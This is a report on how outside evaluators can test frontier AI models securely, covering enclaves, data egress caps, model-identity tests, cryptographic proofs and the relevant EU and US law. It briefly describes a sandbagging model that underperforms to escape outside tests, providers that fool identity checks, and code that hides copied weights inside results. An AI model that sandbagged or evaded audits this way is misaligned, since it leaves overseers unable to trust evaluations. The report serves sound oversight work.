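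The overhead is unlikely to stop an evaluation. At 33%, it would lengthen a six-minute analysis to about eight minutes, a trivial increase compared with the time people take to agree on the terms. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest reducing the overhead by having vLLM run only the layers with hooks in eager mode and replay the rest from the recording. An evaluator who reads one layer out of 80 would then avoid most of the overhead.

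OpenMined's advertising for its November event cited 5–7% extra inference time on a 744-billion-parameter model, which matches the June result for ordinary inference. For the deeper audits it was promoting, 33% is the more relevant figure.

These two figures may not hold on newer hardware. On Nvidia's B300 chips, Verma and Drean measured an overhead of about 1% with an engine Nvidia had adapted for enclaves. With vLLM, the overhead was about 30% under heavy use and over 100% when few requests ran at once. Phala, another supplier of enclave services, found that vLLM lost about 10% of its speed on one chip and about 26% on the much faster B300. As chips get faster, the encrypted connection takes up a larger share of the total time. Nvidia also says that small units of work are slowed the most, and eager mode produces many of them.

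The older chips have lower overhead but are less secure. On the H200, confidential mode doesn't encrypt the links between graphics chips, according to Verma and Drean. A model the size of GLM-5.1 has to be spread over several chips, which constantly exchange partial results, and someone with physical access to the machine might be able to read that traffic. A developer with secret weights would therefore have good reason to use the newer chips, which encrypt these links, despite their higher overhead.

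Evaluators can also fine-tune a model in an enclave, which is useful for detecting sandbagging. Verma and Drean trained the 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4 on eight H200s. The enclave reduced training speed by 18% when they updated all the weights and by 32% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA does less calculation per step, so the fixed time the enclave adds is a larger share of the total.

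### How much data may leave

Egress control limits and checks what leaves the protected environment. The simplest form caps the number of bytes. How well a cap protects the weights depends on how much data the evaluator needs to take out.

Consider a model with 80 layers and a hidden vector of 8,192 numbers, each stored in two bytes. One token's activations take up

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes

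or about 1.3 megabytes. An evaluation that covers 500,000 tokens, roughly the length of a few long novels, would produce about 655 gigabytes.

| What leaves | Size |
|---|---|
| A 744-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter | 744 GB |
| All activations for 500,000 tokens | 655 GB |
| The same model compressed to half a byte per parameter | 372 GB |
| Activations from one layer for 500,000 tokens | 8.2 GB |
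| One four-byte probe score for each token | 2 MB |

A cap high enough for all the activations offers almost no protection, because it would also let through 88% of the model, or the whole model in compressed form. If the probe runs on the server, the evaluator needs only 2 megabytes, and the developer can set a cap of, say, 10 megabytes. Copying the weights would then take more than 74,000 evaluations of that size.

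A limit on transfer speed works in much the same way. At one megabit per second, the probe scores would take 16 seconds to send and the full model about 69 days. That would give the developer time to notice someone copying the model, provided that someone is monitoring the connection and it doesn't stay open for months.

A small cap also helps against reconstruction through probes. In the toy example, an evaluator who used the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) would get the scores 2 and 1, which together are the hidden vector. Recovering a vector of 8,192 numbers this way takes 8,192 probes, whose scores take up about 33 kilobytes. A cap of 10 megabytes would therefore let an evaluator recover the vectors for about 305 tokens at one layer. Solving for the weights of a linear step of that width takes at least 8,192 independent vectors and the step's outputs, so the evaluator would reach the cap long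 before collecting enough data.

Like a query limit, the cap works best as a total, and it has to include later evaluations. Several evaluators studying the same model could still combine their results.

Small secrets are much harder to protect. A 20-page description of a training method is about 60 kilobytes of plain text, so 10 megabytes would hold more than 150 such documents. The model's width is a single number, which an error message could reveal by accident, for instance by stating that a probe has 4,096 numbers but the layer has 8,192. McCann-Sayles and Verma point out that developers may regard even the size of the weights or of the serving code as highly sensitive.

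The evaluator's code could also disguise copied data as results. A file of 500,000 "probe scores" can hold 2 megabytes of any data, including part of the code that runs the model, and a check on the file's size and format would not detect this. Letting the evaluator choose from a fixed set of operations, instead of running arbitrary code, is safer because it controls how the scores are produced. Rounding also helps by limiting how much data the file can hold. If each score can take only 16 values, it needs half a byte, and the file shrinks to 250 kilobytes.

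These restrictions make some analyses worse. Rounded scores are usually good enough to tell whether a probe reacted, but they may hide a small difference between two versions of a model. An average over the whole text would leak almost nothing, but the evaluator could no longer see which sentence caused a high reading. Exploratory work suffers most, because researchers often look through raw activations when they don't yet know what to measure. Training a new probe is less of a problem, because the evaluator can send labelled examples and the server can fit and test the probe without releasing any activations.

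A developer could reasonably give evaluators a small data allowance for routine scores and let them apply for more when a finding needs closer study. One layer's activations for 1,000 suspicious tokens come to about 16 megabytes. That would be a modest exception, and it might be enough for evaluators to find out what the model was doing.

### Searching training data without reading it

Access to training data raises similar problems. An evaluator may want to know whether a model learned from documents about dangerous pathogens, while the developer wants to protect its data and the privacy of people who appear in it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested a solution with OpenMined.

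EleutherAI held a private dataset of more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web text, but the UK's AI Security Institute had supplied a non-public set with a lot of information about three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, influenza viruses and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The project used these fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

As in the 2024 enclave pilot, the evaluator wrote a program, tested it on mock data, and submitted it through PySyft. EleutherAI could approve it or ask for changes before running it on the real documents.

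The search used a standard method called TF-IDF, which scores a document by how often it contains a word and how rare that word is elsewhere:

score = (frequency in the document) × log(N / n)

Here N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. With natural logarithms, a word found in 20 of 200,000 documents gets a rarity factor of about 9.2, while a word found in half of them gets about 0.7.

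The search flagged about 60 documents. EleutherAI's staff inspected them and gave the evaluator a summary but not the documents. Project members knew which documents were relevant, so they could also measure how well the search had worked.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
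| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The word "subtilis" worked best, probably because people write it in fewer ways than the other names. For RSV, about eight out of nine flagged documents were false alarms, and the search missed 40% of the relevant documents, many of which were about products and reagents.

EleutherAI argues that the search was good enough because it only had to establish whether the data contained the agents at all. If each miss were independent, a search that finds only 57% of relevant documents would miss all five relevant documents in a dataset 1.5% of the time. But the misses had a pattern, so the search could miss every relevant document in a dataset if they were all of the kind it handles badly.

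An evaluator with direct access would read some of the results and improve the search. This is difficult with mock data, which lacks the spellings and abbreviations in the real documents. EleutherAI concluded that evaluators should measure their method's accuracy on other data before submitting the method. The developer could also release a few sample documents to help evaluators understand the method's mistakes.

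Even a count of matching documents can reveal private information. If an evaluator asks how many documents contain a sentence from a novel, an answer of one or more means the developer probably trained on the book. A developer worried about copyright claims would have a reason to reject that query, and the evaluator might have no way to tell whether the developer was protecting a trade secret or concealing a problem. The parties can reduce such disputes by agreeing in advance which topics searches may cover.

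The project's greatest weakness was that the evaluator couldn't verify the result. EleutherAI held the data, ran the program and reviewed the output. It says that proving the right program ran on the promised data is an important task for future work. An enclave could provide part of that proof by signing a record of the program and a fingerprint of the dataset. But it couldn't prove that the model was trained on that dataset, because a developer could remove troubling documents from the copy it offered for inspection.

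## How can an evaluator check which model is answering?

An evaluator who uses an API usually has to trust the developer's claim about which model produced the replies. Remote analysis of a model's internals has the same weakness, since a probe's score is only useful if the probe ran on the right model.

The developer could be running an older version of the model, or a quantised one, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. It could also have added a filter or a system prompt, or be treating the evaluator's account differently from a customer's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two tricks that are harder to catch. A provider can send only some requests to a cheaper model, or it can recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model.

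Mismatches can also happen by accident. A busy service may redirect requests to a less loaded model, or someone may forget a setting. Most research on the problem concerns resellers, who save money by serving a cheaper model. A developer under evaluation would instead want to look safer or more capable.

### Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry

The best-known mismatch between the model tested and the model released involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta released it in April 2025, the company advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on user votes and formerly called Chatbot Arena. The score belonged to "an experimental chat version", which ranked second on the site, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled replies that voters had seen. LMArena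 then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that voters had judged and planned to test the released version too, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not forbid customised models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

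People could spot the difference between the released model and the one on LMArena because Meta had published the released model's weights. An identity test would not have helped LMArena, because it received the experimental model that the label described. The mistake was to treat that model's score as evidence about the released model. Evaluators therefore need to know whether the API served the agreed version throughout the test and whether the public later received that version.

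### Comparing two sets of replies

The usual statistical check compares replies from the API with replies from a reference, which is a copy of the model that the evaluator trusts. Suppose the evaluator asks both to pick a number from 1 to 10. The reference picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 replies, and the API picks it in 25 of 50. If both had the same preference, the best estimate of that preference would be 725 out of 1,050, or 69%, so the API should have picked 7 about 34.5 times. The chi-squared statistic measures the gap:

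χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The sum covers four counts (the sevens and the other numbers from each source) and comes to about 8.9. Two identical models would produce a gap this large in about 0.3% of tests.

Longer replies are harder to compare because two of them almost never match exactly. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. They then combined three averages:

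D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here k is the number of matching positions, a and a′ are two replies from the reference, and b and b′ are two from the API. If pairs of reference replies match in 12 places on average, pairs of API replies in 11, and mixed pairs in 10, then D = 12 + 11 − 20 = 3. If the models were identical, all three averages would be about the same, so D would be about zero. To check whether 3 is unusually large, the evaluator can shuffle the two sets of replies together many times and recalculate D each time.

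The false-alarm rate of such a test is the chance that it flags an honest API, and its power is the chance that it catches a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 replies to each, Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 5% and reached a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

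They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights by as much as a different model would. All the endpoints of Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

### Evasion and honest differences

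Cai and colleagues tried several checks against a provider that wants to avoid detection. Asking a model for its name failed because the provider could use a system prompt to make it give another one. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's writing style distinguished a model from its quantised version only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues also failed when the provider mixed models. When a quantised model wrote 20% of the replies, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

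Log-probabilities gave a much stronger signal but varied slightly with the chips and software. Even with randomness turned off, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the same model on the researchers' own machines.

These honest differences make it hard to set a fair threshold. Providers choose their own temperature, add penalties for repeated words or insert a default system prompt, often without telling anyone. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for such choices. The evaluator runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising it finds each reply from the API:

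z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

For each token, s is the negative logarithm of its probability, H is the expected value of s under the model, and σ² is the variance of s. The evaluator then finds the temperature at which the z scores centre on about zero. This removes most of the effect of a change of settings, which shifts the whole batch, but leaves replies from another model as outliers. The evaluator counts the replies with a z above 3 and compares the count with what honest set-ups produce.

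With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 apparently honest endpoints. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three settings, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on the developer's own platform and writing long replies, and the test caught it at most 7% of the time. This failure matters to evaluators because a developer that served them the wrong model would probably use a closely related version.

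The main experiments for both tests use open-weight models as the reference. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) included closed models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They asked five simple multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compared the answers with a stored set from the developer's official API, much as in the example with the number 7.

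| Test | Reference | Requests | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Samples from a trusted copy | About 250 | 77.4% median power against quantised and watermarked models | Mixtures of models |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights | 200 | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | The previous release of the same model |
| Miao and colleagues | A trusted API | 250 | Over 99.5% correct for four models, when the substitute writes every reply | Cannot tell a new model from a new prompt or tool |

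The last test costs at most 5 cents per audit for those four models, once someone has collected the reference answers.

### Closed models have no independent reference

For a closed model, the only reference available for comparison is usually the developer's own API, which is little help if the evaluator doubts the developer. Miao and colleagues can show that a reseller's model behaves differently from OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI is running the model it names.

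Evaluators can still check for consistency. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing new replies with earlier ones from the same API, which would show whether the model changed during the test. If the model is already public, an evaluator could also compare the replies it gets with those sent to an ordinary customer account that the developer cannot link to the evaluator. A difference might reveal special treatment. The evaluation contract should allow such an account, since some developers ban people who hide their identity.

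These comparisons don't work for an unreleased model, which has no public version, or for a helpful-only model, which should behave differently from the public one. It would be better for a trusted institute to hold a copy of the weights, perhaps in an enclave, and rerun a random sample of the evaluator's prompts. That would give the evaluator an independent reference without giving it the weights.

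Passing a statistical test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, notes that a pass doesn't certify that a reseller is serving the advertised model, because the test covers only the samples collected. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) shows that a provider can adapt a weaker model to pass identity tests.

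A provider that knows which account belongs to the evaluator can give it special treatment without recognising the questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) addresses this by hiding the questions. The provider commits to a database, and the evaluator looks up entries through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which ones it requested. The provider therefore can't behave better just for the audit. But the database must be finite, so this approach suits a loan-scoring model better than a chatbot that accepts any text.

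### Committing to the weights

Cryptography can replace some of this trust. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, for example a hash of the file. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, and the developer can't find a different file that produces the same hash. If the developer publishes a single commitment for evaluators and customers, it can't later claim that the evaluator tested some other model.

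A commitment to a model's weights doesn't by itself show that those weights produced a particular reply. A zero-knowledge proof can show this without revealing the weights. These proofs rely on random checks that are much quicker than repeating the whole calculation.

Suppose a developer claims that

[1 2; 3 4] × [2 0; 1 3] = [4 6; 10 13]

where semicolons separate the rows. The last number should be 12. To check the claim, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5. Multiplying the second table by them gives (2, 16), and multiplying the first table by that result gives (34, 70). The claimed answer gives (34, 75), so it must be wrong. For tables with thousands of rows, this takes far less work than multiplying them again. A zero-knowledge proof lets the verifier make comparable checks on numbers that stay hidden.

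South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used short proofs of this kind to show that a model with fixed, private weights had reached a stated score. Their method uses public test inputs, so it doesn't protect an evaluator's secret questions.

In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) also proved how a model was trained. The developer can then answer a question about the training data, such as whether it includes a copyrighted work, and prove that the answer is correct for the data the model learned from. EleutherAI's search of private training data lacked this link between dataset and model. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues worked with image classifiers and simple recommender systems, and their method reveals the model's architecture.

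### What proofs cost now

Proofs for large language models used to be very slow, and some still are. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that a proof for GPT-2 Large with only 16 tokens of context took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older system zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

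*Sable* (2026), published in November, is much faster. It needs 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. At that rate, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take about

32 billion × 1,000 × 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds = 15 to 24 seconds

on one graphics chip. The rate is 40 to 64 times lower than zkLLM's, partly because of better hardware. However, Sable does not yet hide the weights. Its authors compare it with FlashProve, another 2026 system, which does hide them and has proved the output of a much larger model at 0.56 picoseconds per active parameter and token. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. FlashProve's test used a fairly short context of 1,024 tokens, and longer texts cost more per token because attention compares every token with those before it.

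An evaluator who looks for rare behaviour might collect 30,000 replies. If each proof covered 1,000 tokens and took 15 to 24 seconds, proving them all would take one chip five to eight days. A developer could spare that much chip time, and the evaluator could avoid most of it by demanding proofs for only a random sample. If the developer faked 5% of the replies and had to prove 100 that the evaluator chose afterwards, it would escape detection only 0.6% of the time. Proving hacking exercises that run to millions of tokens would take far more computation.

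The commitment also takes time, but the developer makes it only once per model version. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, committing to the weights took 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day and a half.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much quicker method. The developer first commits to every intermediate number in the calculation, a step that took 5.8 milliseconds in a test. The developer then reveals the numbers and weights along one path through the network for checking. A developer could accept revealing this much for a few checks, but repeated checks would gradually expose more of the model.

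Language models choose tokens at random, so even with a perfect proof of which model ran, a developer could run the genuine model ten times and submit only the safest reply. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing the random seed and having the proof cover the token choices as well.

### Attestable Audits

An enclave can provide similar evidence without the heavy mathematics, as long as everyone trusts the hardware. The enclave pilots described earlier were designed mainly to keep secrets during a test. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, also wanted to show users that the model they were talking to was the one that had passed the test. Their method has three steps:

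1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the test, an enclave quantises it. The enclave signs a record that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the smaller one. Developers can skip this step if the model already fits.
2. **Audit.** The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the evaluator uploads the encrypted questions and test code. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall result. A signed record links that result to the hashes of the model, questions and code, and goes into a public log.
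3. **Inference.** When the model goes into service, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the log. If they don't match, the enclave stops. Otherwise, each reply comes with a signed record that links the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result.

A user's software can check the signature on the reply and look up the audit in the log without needing the weights or the test questions. This check would have exposed the Llama 4 mismatch, because the leaderboard entry and the released model would have had different hashes.

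The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro enclaves cannot use graphics chips, so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Compared with the graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chip, no enclave | $0.12 | 1 |
| Processor, no enclave | $2.61 | 21.7 times |
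| Processor, with enclave | $5.80 | About 48 times |

Schnabl and colleagues put the overhead at 21.7 times the cost of a graphics chip, but their own prices show that this figure leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost. Newer hardware makes both figures obsolete. Cai and colleagues found that a protected H100 lost less than 3% of its total speed when handling 64 requests at once.

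Accuracy is a more lasting concern. The quantised model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test MMLU, while the full model scored 58.9%, though it was also allowed more context. The signed record from the preparation step proves that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. A safety result for the quantised model might not hold for the full one, so the developer should deploy the version that the evaluator tested.

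The scheme is also demanding for the developer, which would have to serve its customers from enclaves for as long as it wanted to offer this proof. In the prototype, everyone had to trust Amazon, which made the enclave technology and ran the cloud.

### The system around the model

The weights are only one part of the system that people use. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a commitment to the weights alone could be identical for both. An evaluator could therefore prove which weights it tested and still know little about which requests the public version refuses.

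Statistical tests measure the behavior of the whole system, so they can't show which part has changed. Mei and colleagues flagged one endpoint in 79% of tests with short replies and 99% of tests with longer ones. The endpoint openly added its own system prompt, but nothing suggested that it was serving the wrong model. Statistical tests therefore work best alongside a proof of which weights are running. If the proof confirms the weights but the replies still differ from the reference, the evaluator knows to check the prompts, filters and settings.

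Developers could extend the commitment to the system prompt, filter versions, sampling settings and tool descriptions by listing them and publishing a hash of the list along with the hash of the weights. An enclave could then check that it was running everything on the list.

This would create a difficulty, because developers often have good reasons to change a filter. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the developer should be able to block it without waiting for a full evaluation. The evaluation contract could require the whole evaluation again when the weights change, but only the safeguard tests and a check for false refusals when a filter changes.

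Tools are harder to specify in advance, because a developer can commit to the code of a web search tool but not to the pages it will return next week. Evaluators who test a model with live tools can save everything the tools return, so that others can repeat the test with the same material.

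## What access do laws and standards require?

An evaluator can ask for activations, a month of testing time or proof of which model is answering, but the developer can usually refuse. Laws can impose a duty to disclose, which requires a developer to report what testing it has done, and a separate duty to grant access, which requires it to open the model to someone else. A developer that has never let an outsider test its models can satisfy a duty to disclose by reporting that fact.

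### The European Commission's right to test models

The EU's AI Act contains a duty to grant access. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission may request access to a general-purpose model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model to check whether a company is obeying the Act when the documents it has supplied are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Before making a formal request, the AI Office may discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company. The request must state its legal basis, the reasons for it, the deadline and the fines for refusing. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual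 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, specifies how much access the European Commission can request under Article 92, which leaves this undefined. The Commission can request an API, source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, or the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can request all the access the company's employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. Unlike Apollo Research's proposed rule of equal access, the regulation would let the Commission's experts study a model's activations even if the developer had never done so.

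The regulation also addresses several weaknesses of commercial APIs. The Commission can set minimum speed and capacity, so a company can't grant access and then make it too slow to use. It can also order the company to switch off logging where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This protects the test questions, but the developer loses records that would help it notice a stolen login. The Commission would find it hard to confirm that logging had stopped, as private evaluators do when a developer promises to stop it, but a company that ignored the order would be breaking the law.

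The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or ordinary procurement, from a standing list, or directly from the scientific panel. The experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment. The company can object if it thinks an expert is unqualified or not independent, but the Commission decides.

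These powers are broad, but they belong to the Commission, so METR or a university group can't use Article 92 to demand a model for its own research. The Commission also needs enough skilled staff to use them. In July 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. By early December 2026 the detailed rules had been in force for less than four months, too short a time to judge how well they work.

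### What the Code of Practice offers evaluators

Private evaluators have more to gain from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but does not expressly require them to use outside evaluators. The code adds that commitment, but it doesn't bind companies that haven't signed. Meta refused to sign when the code came out in July 2025.

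The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Appendix 3.4 lists what every evaluation team should receive, and Appendix 3.5 extends this to external evaluators.

| | What the code provides for |
|---|---|
| Model access | Activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, "as appropriate" |
| Information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate for the risk and the method |
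| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; for most of them, at least 20 business days is appropriate |
| Resources | Computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering support |

The engineering support includes looking for software bugs and refusals that make a model seem less capable than it is. This could prevent mistakes such as testing a model with the wrong safeguard settings.

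The code gives 20 business days as an example. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call it a requirement, which slightly overstates it. A developer could argue that a familiar automated test needs less time, and an evaluator could argue that a new method needs more. Evaluators can still cite the figure in negotiations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

Under Appendix 3.5, signatories also promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluator's express permission. Logs that record only the account, time and volume of data would probably comply, but logs of full prompts would need that permission.

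In return, evaluators must have suitable security and agree to protect confidential information. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights. This rule should have less effect on evaluators who can only send requests through an API than on those who work on the developer's systems.

Two of the code's provisions could conflict over query limits. Appendix 4.3 lists output limits as one way to stop someone from extracting unreleased weights through an interface. Appendix 3.2 lists adjusting rate limits as one way to make sure that a test brings out a model's full abilities. A query cap based on the test plan would satisfy both.

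### When a developer can do without outside evaluators

One of the code's two exemptions from external testing applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator, despite searching early and promptly notifying those it identified. The code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that made such a call and then allowed another 20 business days for testing would need at least eight weeks before release, plus time to agree on a contract. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead with the release but must take into account the extra uncertainty from the missing tests.

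The other exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities linked to that harm. The developer may disregard a small increase that doesn't materially raise the risk.
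- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

The exemption applies to each risk separately, so a new model might need no outside test for biological weapons but still need one for cyberattacks.

It makes sense not to repeat a month of testing for a trivial update. The problem is that the developer decides whether the update is trivial, partly on the basis of quick benchmarks. Suppose the reference model can answer 70% of questions of a certain kind and the new one 73%. If each takes a separate test of 500 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points:

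√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 500) ≈ 0.029

There is then about a 15% chance that the better model gets the same score or a lower one. The code tells developers to leave a safety margin for measurement errors like this, but doesn't specify how large it should be. A model that sandbags would cause a more serious error, because its low scores could help exempt it from the outside tests most likely to reveal its abilities.

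### What "appropriate" leaves open

The code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these three options to AL1, AL2 and AL3.

Charnock and colleagues start their argument for AL1 as the minimum with the code's rules for models already on sale, which require developers to give some outsiders the chain of thought and the model version with the fewest safeguards. Sharing these before release should carry similar risks and costs, so they conclude that evaluators should probably get them then too. They treat AL2 as the state of the art because companies had already offered each of its main functions to someone, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. For example, OpenAI and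 Anthropic had given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety classifiers and details of how they worked. AL3 goes beyond the state of the art because nobody was known to have tried outside white-box testing on a closed model.

This interpretation is reasonable, but parts of the code support a higher minimum. According to one recital, appropriate measures "will often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. On that reading, a new leading model would usually need AL2, and AL1 would be enough only for clearly low-risk models. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar division and note that best practice isn't always enough to comply.

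The code also lists activations and gradients, which belong to AL3, among the kinds of access an evaluation team may need. The list is introduced by "including" followed immediately by "as appropriate", so a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need them. Without "as appropriate", they would be compulsory, because the code's glossary defines a list after "including" as a minimum.

The definition of best practice is also partly circular, because it means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best. If every developer refuses to share activations, sharing them can't become best practice, however useful they are to evaluators. The code limits this problem by requiring developers to record why they chose a standard and to give the AI Office their reasons on request. The AI Office can therefore challenge a weak justification, but an evaluator who received too little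 access has no right of appeal under the code.

### Access after release

Signatories also promise free access for "an adequate number" of independent evaluators once a model is on the market. These evaluators should get the most capable version on sale, its chain of thought if there is one, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can give this access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies.

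The promised access goes beyond the researcher programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, which cover only public models with standard safeguards. But the promise doesn't mention activations, gradients or fine-tuning. The developer chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, which may be stricter for versions with fewer safeguards.

Developers have more freedom to look at evaluators' results after a model's release than before it. After release, they can store and analyse the results to assess and reduce systemic risk, but they can't train models on the test inputs or outputs without permission.

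### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is mainly a disclosure law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers of leading models: publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The law therefore helps the public find out whether a company used outside evaluators, but it doesn't give those evaluators a right to test anything. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*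 explains that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits.

In September 2026 California added two laws about auditors. One of them, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one or to undergo an audit. It gives developers a modest incentive to do so, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

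The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out the audits it covers without registering. SB 813 defines such audits as checks on the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might not count as an audit unless it was part of such a check.

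Both laws regulate auditors but do not give them access to models. They could still make access easier to negotiate, because a developer that now has to vet each evaluator's independence and security could rely partly on the state's checks. SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to withdraw an auditor's recognition.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but lets them decide how much access to give outside evaluators. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

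### Proposals in Congress

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than the state laws. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before House committees.

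Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this kind of auditing, says the government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. The bill would hold both developers and auditors to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. It would not specify a test method, so auditors could adopt new ones, such as activation verbalizers, without waiting for Congress.

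Compulsory audits would strengthen evaluators' bargaining position but would not guarantee them deep access to a model. An auditor could assess a company's safety procedures largely from documents and interviews, but would also need to fine-tune the model to find out whether it conceals its abilities. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the plan for third-party safety reviews. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules, so it could replace parts of California's and New York's laws.

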